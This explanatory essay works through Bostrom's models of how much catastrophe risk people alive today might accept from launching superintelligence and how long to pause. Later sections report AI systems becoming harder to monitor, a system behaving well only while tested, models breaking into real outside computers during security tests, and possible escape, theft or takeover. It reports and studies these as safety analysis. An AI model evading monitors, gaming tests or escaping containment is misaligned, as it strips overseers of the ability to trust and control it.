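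Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. One commenter on the LessWrong version suspected that he had chosen the number to get interesting tables, since a lifespan of a million years would favor an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or insinuate the opposite.

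Once lifespans reach many centuries, their exact length makes little difference to how much risk could leave people better off. Whether medicine stops aging at all matters much more, as does whether people value distant years as much as near ones. The table applies the launch-or-never comparison to several lifespans, first counting all years equally and then using the 3 percent discount rate from Bostrom's later models. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today.

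| Remaining life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, all years equal | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 years (roughly the effect of curing all cancer) | 5% | 2% |
| 52 years (roughly the effect of cutting adult mortality by two thirds) | 23% | 10% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1 million years | 99.996% | 45% |

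"Acceptable" here means only that launching gives more expected life than never launching. Discounting cuts the highest acceptable risk for a 1,400-year life by more than half. With discounting, making that life seven hundred times longer raises the limit by about one percentage point.

Risk aversion also lowers the limit. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, though the simple model treats it as an even trade. He allows for this with a utility function in which each extra year adds less than the one before. With the curvature he takes from health economics, the undiscounted limit for 1,400 years falls only to 93 percent. But the same curvature implies that a person would accept up to a 40 percent chance of death to double her remaining life, which still seems reckless. If someone would accept at most a 10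 percent chance, and her preferences follow the same type of curve for much longer lives, her limit for 1,400 years is about 42 percent. Nobody has faced such a choice, so it is hard to know whether the curve holds for lives that long.

### The comparison with never launching

A commenter said the model showed that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that saying so "would risk being highly misleading", because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under its assumptions.

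A catastrophe risk below 97 percent makes launching better for existing people than never launching, but it doesn't show whether launching now is better than waiting. Suppose the risk is 90 percent today. Launching now gives people 140 expected years, well above the 40 they would have if AI were never launched. But if ten years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting gives them about 610, even after allowing for those who die in the meantime.

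The average also doesn't show how the years are spread. In this case, an expectation of 140 years comes with a nine in ten chance of dying immediately. Nor does the calculation depend on whether everyone shares one fate. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected fraction of people a launch kills, so a 97 percent chance of killing everyone counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people.

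The 40-year figure leaves out any future nuclear war, engineered pandemic or similar disaster that superintelligence might have prevented, and including them would strengthen the case for launching. Another commenter guessed that such disasters have a probability of perhaps 1 percent a year. If they added a full percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of death, and superintelligence removed that danger, people would have about 29 years left without superintelligence instead of 40. The limit would rise from 33 to 52 percent for a 60-year life, but only from 97 to 98 percent for a 1,400-year life.

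### Current estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different things. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company to warn about the risk. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, that is, to make its goals match what people want.

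Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, also issued a warning that week. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and warned that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His estimate is often listed as 46 percent, for example in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), but that number dates from 2023 and covers much more than death. It was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only a 20 percent chance that most humans would die in that period, and about half of that came from causes other than an AI takeover, such as more destructive wars.

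Other well-known estimates are even vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

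*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely the same outcomes were to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, which suggests these answers are rough guesses at best.

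Critics dispute the survey, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. Self-selection can have a big effect elsewhere. People at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent when asked a similar question beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

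Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were less worried. In March 2026 they put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points, Growiec and Prettner report. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero. The survey also found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the spread in these estimates.

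| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | About 3% | AI wipes out all or nearly all humans by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
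| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turns out catastrophic |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | AI catastrophe (in his book with Nate Soares, everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence) |

The model's input is the probability that a launch now would kill the people alive today, and hardly any of these estimates measure that. Several include outcomes that people would survive, which makes them too high for this purpose. Others are too low because they allow for nobody building superintelligence in the period. If Hubinger thought there was an even chance of that, and that only superintelligence could kill everyone, his 10 percent would imply a risk of at least 20 percent from a launch. Most forecasters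 presumably also expect developers to do more safety work first, so a launch now would be more dangerous than the one they are forecasting.

Even with generous allowances for all this, most of the estimates are far below 97 percent, though Yudkowsky's could be above or below that. On Bostrom's figures, launching would still be better than never launching at a 95 percent risk, so the simple model can favor launching even for someone who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone.

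The limit on acceptable risk falls to 15 percent if superintelligence adds twenty years to people's lives and they discount later years at 3 percent. The researchers' mean estimate is slightly higher than that, and Amodei's range includes it. For people who accept those estimates, launching now looks better than never launching only if they expect superintelligence to defeat aging or greatly improve their quality of life.

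In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's survey of national security professionals, 61 percent said the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached or passed their limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. However, they were judging national policy, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

### Surviving a takeover

In the simple model, everyone either dies at the launch or lives for centuries. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might take over without killing everyone. He concludes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above the highest tolerable probability of extinction, plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions.

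Some researchers who take the danger seriously expect some people to survive an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation and has about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction, though he warns that the subject is very speculative. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly thought that if AI took over, billions of deaths were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". A superintelligence might keep humans alive if it cared about them even slightly, because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. But it might also kill billions while seizing control, or kill the survivors to stop them from building a rival AI.

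The effect on the limit depends on how well the survivors live. The table covers the case where a takeover kills half of all people and life afterward is as good as it is now.

| Result of a takeover | Highest acceptable takeover probability if success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half survive and live another 40 years | 98.6% | 50% |
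| Half survive and live as long as after a success | 100% | 66.7% |

Bostrom's 100 percent figure therefore requires the superintelligence that took over to give the survivors rejuvenation, or let them develop it, as well as spare their lives. That is possible, since the treatment would take few of its resources, but it is a lot to expect from a system that has just killed four billion people. If the survivors get only ordinary lives, the 97 percent limit barely changes. Survival makes more difference when the possible medical gains are modest, because forty years of ordinary life is then a large part of what people could have had even without a catastrophe.

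### Outcomes worse than death

Survivors could also have lives so bad that they would rather be dead. One commenter on Bostrom's paper thinks this typically results from nearly succeeding at alignment. In his example, powerful people align AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Such an AI might be working as its owners intended, so research that only makes AI obey its owners would not reduce this danger and could increase it.

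Another commenter replied that there is no economic reason to keep people in servitude once machines do every job better. He argued that even if the rich are mostly selfish, selfish people often help others when they have to give up almost nothing to do it. He thought that even a luxurious utopia run by an all-powerful tech executive, with everyone brainwashed into gratitude, might be better than a world with death and suffering. His critics answered that powerful people often want to dominate others for its own sake. If thousands of them had complete control over everyone else, some would probably be sadists, and their victims could not resist or leave. One critic compared this to the power people already have over farm animals, and implied that it has led few of them to become vegan.

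Bostrom's model excludes all of this because it requires the quality weights to be positive. He keeps to "mundane" considerations, which he defines as those that most educated modern people would understand and not find outlandish. He argues that "arcane" considerations are harder to grasp and would obscure simpler points. He also notes that including them may make expected remaining lifespan infinite with or without superintelligence, which would make comparing life expectancies useless.

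One reader assumed that Bostrom had left out extreme suffering because it was too arcane. Another objected that fates worse than death are "hardly arcane" and occur every day. This seems right, since torture and slavery are familiar from history and the news, and Bostrom's list of arcane topics does not include suffering. The same commenter added that medicine able to repair any injury or disease could also keep a victim alive and in pain far longer than is possible now. Anyone who finds a good life of 1,400 years plausible enough to model can't easily dismiss suffering of that length as too strange.

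It is easy to add such outcomes to the model. Let *y* be the probability of a life that lasts 1,400 years, each of them *b* times as bad as an ordinary year is good, and let *x* still be the probability of immediate death. Launching then beats never launching when

*x* + (1 + *b*) × *y* < 97.1%

If each year of this fate is as bad as an ordinary year is good, a one-point increase in its probability counts as much as a two-point increase in the risk of death. If each year is ten times as bad, a one-point increase counts as much as an eleven-point increase in the risk of death. In that second case, the highest acceptable probability of this fate is 8.8 percent with no risk of death and 7 percent with a 20 percent risk of death.

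## How long would existing people gain by waiting for safer AI?

Even a catastrophe risk far below the 97 percent limit may be worth reducing before a launch. Bostrom works out how long to wait by finding the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

### The stopping rule

The yearly mortality hazard is again *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p₀*. Safety progress lowers that probability by a constant fraction *g* every year, so after *t* years it is *p₀*e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105.

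A launch after *t* years gives each person an expected

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*

remaining years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

Setting the derivative of E(*t*) to zero gives the best date, which comes when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

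(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this stopping level is about 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes eight months to fall that far, and one that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years. If the risk is already below the stopping level, launching immediately is best for existing people.

When the risk is 50 percent, safety work removes about 5.3 percentage points of risk a year, which is worth 74 expected years to each person (0.053 × 1,400). A person who waits also gets to live that year, but she has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during it and missing a launch worth 700 expected years, a loss of 17.5. Waiting is clearly better at this level of risk. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and people have more to lose by dying before the launch. The gains and losses are equal at 18.6 percent, so that is the stopping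 level.

The table shows the results for a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress.

| Launch after | Catastrophe probability at launch | Chance of living to see the launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 79% | 910 |
| 15 years | 10% | 69% | 876 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |

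Any wait of up to about 28 years gives a higher life expectancy than launching immediately, and launching five years before or after the best date reduces life expectancy by only about 4 percent. With a 20 percent starting risk, the eight-month wait adds only about ten months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so a person could reasonably ignore the difference.

The best launch date for people alive today can still be very dangerous. A commenter who rebuilt the model from Bostrom's appendix noted that with a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent yearly safety progress, the risk is still 32 percent at the best launch date. Waiting several more decades would make the launch nearly safe, but most people alive today would be dead by then.

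### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The next table gives the stopping level and the best wait for different rates of safety progress.

| Yearly safety progress | Stopping level | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | 93% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 16.9 years |
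| 1% | 69% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the deaths that year, so the stopping level is high and most starting risks are already below it. Faster progress makes it worth waiting for a much safer launch, but if progress is fast enough, that takes only a few years. Waits are therefore longest at intermediate rates of progress. From a 50 percent risk, the formula gives a wait of at most about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by just under 8 percent a year. From a 20 percent risk, the maximum is 3.3 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 24 percent a year.

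For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, Bostrom's published table lists 14.3 years instead of 31.4, the same figure it gives for an 80 percent risk. The commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms it. Launching after 14.3 years would give people about 185 expected years, compared with 218 if they waited 31.4.

### Discounting, a better life and risk aversion

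So far every year of life has counted equally. If people discount later years at a yearly rate *ρ*, the stopping level becomes

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *ρ* + *r*)

so discounting always lengthens the wait in this version of the model. The reason is that it shrinks the prize. At 3 percent, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and an ordinary 40-year one about 18, so the long life is less than twice as valuable. With 10 percent safety progress, the stopping level drops from 18.6 to 15.1 percent, and the best wait from a 20 percent risk grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

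Bostrom then assumes that life is better after launch and, finally, adds risk aversion. Each column in this table keeps the changes from the columns before it. The starting risk is 50 percent throughout.

| Yearly safety progress | Expected life years | With a 3% discount rate | With life twice as good after launch | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
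| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The assumptions about preferences matter most when safety progress is slow. With no progress, a 3 percent discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to no launch at all. With 0.1 percent annual progress, the same discount rate gives a wait of 142 years. Fewer than 3 percent of people alive today would survive that long at the model's constant mortality rate, and in reality nobody would. When safety improves by half or more each year, the discount rate changes the wait by less than a month.

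If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, doubling the quality of life after launch raises the risk level at which people should stop waiting from 15 to 25 percent. People who face a 20 percent risk should then launch at once instead of waiting 2.6 years. A better life after launch can also make discounting shorten the wait, because impatient people want that life sooner. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life gets no better. Even when life becomes twice as good, discounting lengthens the wait if the risk falls by less than about 2.4 percent a year.

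To model risk aversion, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74. This exponent comes from studies of how people value length of life, which typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85. With a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the adjustment lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. An exponent of 0.65 gives 9.0 years, and 0.85 gives 7.7.

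Some of these longer waits come from the high value the curve assigns to the first years of remaining life, not from improving safety. It is worth securing a couple of those years before taking the risk. At 0.1 percent progress, the risk is still 49.9 percent after the 1.9-year wait. Even when safety does not improve at all, the formula gives a wait of about 1.7 years, so the immediate launch in the published table looks like another error.

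One commenter complained that it is hard to learn anything from waits that range from zero to a thousand years. The extreme figures come from combining a high starting risk with almost no progress and a high discount rate. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says the models mainly illustrate how different assumptions make the launch date earlier or later.

### How much danger do people face while they wait?

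Bostrom cites a simpler timing model from 2021, in which Binder looks for the launch date that maximizes the chance that humanity survives and ends up with aligned superintelligence. Something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could wipe humanity out during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly risk of such an extinction. If the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe falls by 10 percent each year and the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the chance of catastrophe is down to about 1 percent.

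Using a yearly risk of 2.5 percent in Binder's formula raises the stopping level to 19.2 percent, close to Bostrom's 18.6 percent. The two differ because Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch. So nearly all of the gap between 1 percent and 18.6 percent comes from counting individual deaths during the wait rather than only human extinction.

Binder saw that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept more risk than is best for humanity, and concluded that publishing a new safety technique might increase the danger to humanity. The technique could make launching attractive to a selfish developer while the risk was still too high for everyone else. But if the risk falls smoothly and nothing else holds the developer back, the developer would have launched without the technique, at a higher risk, as soon as the risk fell to the level at which a selfish developer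 stops waiting. The technique does harm only if the developer would otherwise have waited longer, perhaps because of a law or because a more careful rival would have launched first.

The 2.5 percent hazard fits people's average remaining lifespan, but the best launch date depends on how many die during the wait. Only about 0.8 percent will die each year in the coming decade, and about 1 percent each year in the decade after. The table compares the resulting waits, assuming 10 percent safety progress and no discounting.

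| Danger during the wait | Stopping level | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes, 0.1% a year (Binder's model) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Expected deaths among people alive today, 0.8–1% a year | 7–8% | About 10 years | About 17 years |
| The same deaths plus a 1% yearly risk from wars, pandemics and other disasters | 14–15% | 3.4 years | About 12 years |
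| Bostrom's constant hazard, 2.5% a year | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |

With realistic death rates, people who face a 20 percent risk should wait about ten years instead of eight months. The third row assumes that a successful launch would remove the additional disaster risk, and the 1 percent figure is a guess. This added risk would have to be large to bring the wait back toward Bostrom's. Much of his case for short waits at moderate risks therefore depends on a mortality rate that today's population will not reach for decades.

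### Does waiting make superintelligence safer?

All of these waits are based on the risk falling over time, which depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose safety research makes any given system 10 percent less dangerous each year, but developers keep building more capable systems, which raises the risk by 10 percent a year. The risk then falls by only 1 percent a year, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait in the undiscounted model drops from 9.4 years to zero.

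Poor progress on safety is a strange reason to immediately build a superintelligence that has an even chance of killing everyone. The argument for doing so holds only if people cannot change the rate of progress. In this example, they could stop making the systems more capable and return to 10 percent progress, which would raise their life expectancy from 700 to 910 years. Doubling the rate to 20 percent would raise it to nearly 1,060. That gain is much larger than the loss of about 35 years from launching five years too early or too late, so improving safety research matters more than choosing the exact launch date.

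Nobody has measured how fast the catastrophe probability is changing, and the available evidence is indirect. One common safeguard is to have an AI system monitor another that is working as an agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and tries to stop it before it does harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests how well this works on leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute had predicted in May that this would probably happen unless developers took effective action. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, that some are weakening faster than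 they had anticipated. They also write that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee their agents will behave as intended.

Other safeguards have improved. A UK government announcement from late 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried.

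None of these results can be turned into a yearly rate of risk reduction for the model. Jailbreaks mostly show how well a system resists misuse, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be dangerous even if nobody tampered with it. Monitoring is closer to that problem, but it is one protection among several, so weaker monitoring does not prove that the overall risk is rising. Weaker monitoring is still a reason not to assume that another year of AI development will automatically reduce the risk by a tenth. The rate could be much lower while capabilities are growing quickly, and higher if developers held capabilities steady and concentrated on safety.

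In the undiscounted model, someone who puts the starting risk at 50 percent and thinks safety progress is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent a year should plan to wait about 6.7 years. If she later learned that the rate was 1 percent and that nobody could raise it, launching immediately would give her more expected years than waiting longer. If she learned that it was 10 percent, she should extend the wait to 9.4 years. But she can adjust her plan only if researchers can tell whether the systems are getting safer, which becomes harder as monitoring gets weaker.

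## At what stage should a slowdown come, and how could it fail?

Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at the same rate every year. Neither assumption is realistic, so he also builds a two-stage model. The first stage, arrival, lasts until somebody has a system that could be deployed. The second is a deliberate pause before that system goes into general use.

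Bostrom expects the pause to be easier to choose than the arrival date. Technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when the capability arrives, but once it exists, a few company leaders or officials may be able to decide what to do with it.

### Why safety might improve fastest at the end

Until the capability exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it does, they can run the real system in confined conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall", a burst of progress right after the capability arrives. Progress then slows as researchers use up the easiest fixes.

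McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that researchers who experiment on the wrong kind of system may learn little about the kind that matters, which is a similar reason to expect later safety work to be more useful. Opponents of an early pause add that before large language models appeared around 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly produced theory.

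The table gives the details of Bostrom's schedule of safety progress, which appeared in the earlier comparison of mortality rates. The last column is calculated backward from the pauses he publishes.

| Time since the capability arrived | Yearly fall in risk | Main safety work | Launching is best once the risk is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | Reshaping the system, probing it while slowly raising its abilities, building in oversight | 2.5% |
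| Next year | 25% | Harder problems, with help from advanced AI tools | 10% |
| Next five years | 5% | Slower work on what remains | 30% |
| After that | 2% | Basic research or entirely new designs | Over 40% |

On this schedule, a 50 percent risk falls to 35 percent in under four months and to 26 percent after 16 months. After five more years, it is still 20 percent. As in the simpler model, when progress is slower, people should stop waiting at a higher level of risk. Many of the best pauses therefore end just as progress slows.

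All of these rates are assumptions. McAleese guesses that progress is roughly steady, with the risk starting at 50 percent and falling by about one percentage point a year. Without a burst of progress, waiting a year after the capability arrives is worth no more than waiting a year before it.

### Arrive early, then wait

The next table gives the best pause when the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the capability arrives and then follows the schedule above. As in Bostrom's fuller models, people discount later years at 3 percent, are averse to risk, and expect life to be twice as good after a launch.

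| Years until the capability arrives | Best pause if today's risk is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 26% |
| 5 | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 20% |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 16% |
| 20 | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 10% |

A later arrival shortens the pause because researchers have already removed some of the risk. Most of these pauses still last through at least the first few months of rapid gains.

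Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also bring the arrival date forward. If today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to get the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. That launch comes 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have arrived if it was expected in five years, and 18.7 years before if it was expected in twenty. If today's risk is 80 percent, the best time to launch is 7.2 years from now, so someone who expects the capability in five years would do best to let it arrive on schedule and pause for 2.2 years.

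These results are the basis for his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year of delay before the capability arrives leads to as many deaths as a year of delay after it, but improves safety less.

The advice depends on two of Bostrom's assumptions, both of which favor speed. The first is that the burst of safety progress would be just as large after a rush as after twenty years of preparation. The second is that shortening the arrival stage adds no danger beyond the loss of the skipped years' safety progress. In practice, researchers would need tools and trained staff ready when the system appeared, and a developer who had cut corners to get there might not have them.

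His model also uses the constant mortality of 2.5 percent a year. Replacing that with the roughly 0.8 percent that today's population faces, and keeping everything else the same, moves the best launch date for an initial risk of 50 percent from 1.3 to about 6.5 years from now. It then hardly matters whether the capability arrives today or in five years, since safety improves by 5 percent in each of the extra years either way. Hurrying therefore gains almost nothing for a person who expects the capability within five years, and helps mainly people who think it would otherwise take a decade or more.

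### A rule instead of a date

Another version of the model drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is. When the capability arrives, the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

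On the schedule above, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. The estimate drops to 24 percent if the system passes and rises to 64 percent if it fails. A launch date fixed in advance cannot take test results into account, so the best plan is a rule for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of results.

If the capability arrives today, the average wait before launch under this rule is 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1 percent, 4.9 years for one at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one at 99 percent. The safest system still waits more than a year because nobody knows at first that its risk is low.

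Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. Compared with the best fixed pause, it delays the launch in this scenario by 14 months and lowers the expected risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety instead improves by 10 percent a year during the five-year stretch, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the expected risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People still gain on balance, because they spend less time waiting for systems that look safe.

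These tests are weak, and Bostrom says they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The system whose risk started at 99 percent still has a true risk of about 38 percent at the average launch, which goes ahead because the system has passed enough tests by luck. A real system might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over, which the model doesn't allow for. Recent evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor makes this more worrying.

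The rule also fails if nobody follows it. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has spent heavily on a system and has a rival close behind will be tempted to dismiss a failed test as a false alarm.

### Can developers hold a finished system safely?

A pause after the capability arrives makes sense only if having a system is much less dangerous than deploying it. The two may be hard to separate. Leading developers already use unreleased models internally, including to write code for the next ones. If the finished system helps with safety research, as Bostrom hopes, people will be relying on it before they know whether they can trust it.

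In the model, the system is also harmless until launch. Suppose launching now carries a 35 percent risk of catastrophe and another year of work would lower it to 26 percent. The chance of a good launch would rise from 65 to 74 percent. But if there is a 12 percent chance of catastrophe during that year because the system escapes or is stolen, the gain disappears, even before counting deaths from other causes that year.

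Containment has already failed with weaker systems. In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into real outside computer systems during security tests, in some cases because a test environment meant to be sealed off had been connected to the internet by mistake. Such mistakes can be fixed, and a model that attacks a real target it takes to be simulated is not necessarily trying to escape. But the pause relies on developers avoiding these mistakes with a far more capable system.

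This suggests slowing down in steps as abilities grow, so that developers can test their containment before a single failure could be fatal. Bostrom's description of the first months is similar, since it includes raising the system's abilities slowly. An earlier slowdown still has a drawback, because researchers would lose the chance to study the real system.

### How a pause could backfire

Attempts to slow AI could also leave people worse off than no attempt. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, and one commenter on his paper answered them almost point by point, calling most straw men.

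If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. If warnings are ignored and no disaster follows, the people who gave them could also lose credibility. The commenter thought a pause in 2023 might have been premature but one in 2026 probably wouldn't be.

A pause might also move the work without stopping it. Development could go underground or shift to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Parties to an international agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. The commenter replied that these are ways a pause could fail, and that they don't show that acceleration is any safer.

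A badly enforced treaty would not justify building superintelligence faster. But people who campaign for a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed, so they have to consider how likely each kind of failure is and whether it would be worse than the present course.

A more specific danger is a hardware overhang, the computing power that accumulates if chips keep improving while a pause stops developers from training new models. When the pause ends, developers can make a sudden leap, and society will have had no time to adjust to the systems in between. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford safety teams. The commenter answered that a proper pause would halt progress in chips and algorithms too. That would solve the problem, but it would require much wider controls, and better algorithms are harder to detect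 than large data centers.

One fear about wider controls is that enforcing them would be oppressive. The commenter pointed out that governments restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and argued that large data centers are no harder to control at present. This comparison holds only while superintelligence needs a large data center. In an extreme case on Bostrom's list, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and inspectors would then have to search ordinary homes.

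A pause also prolongs exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might prevent. McAleese estimates that nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, whereas he thinks a year of safety work removes one point. New technologies such as engineered viruses pose a larger risk, about 8 percent over a century on the estimates he uses, which he considers similar to the risk from AI. If that risk is spread evenly, it is still less than 0.1 points a year, so on his figures a year of delay remains worthwhile unless these dangers are concentrated in the near future.

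For existing people, the worst failure short of catastrophe is a pause that never ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty later made law, and the bans on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift these bans. But pauses can also end. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961, before the treaty existed, and biologists who stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 restarted them under safety rules within a few years.

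In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a 50 percent risk, launching now gives people 700 expected years, waiting until the best date gives 910, and a permanent ban gives 40. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the wait becomes permanent is below about 24 percent. With a 20 percent risk, the best wait adds only ten months of life expectancy, so a 1 in 1,300 chance of its becoming permanent would cancel the benefit.

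Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good. Bostrom mentions that governments and companies might fund more safety work as an easier alternative. But he also fears that a campaign could provoke AI companies to close ranks and push safety researchers aside. The commenter thought this was already happening and that supporters of a pause weren't to blame.

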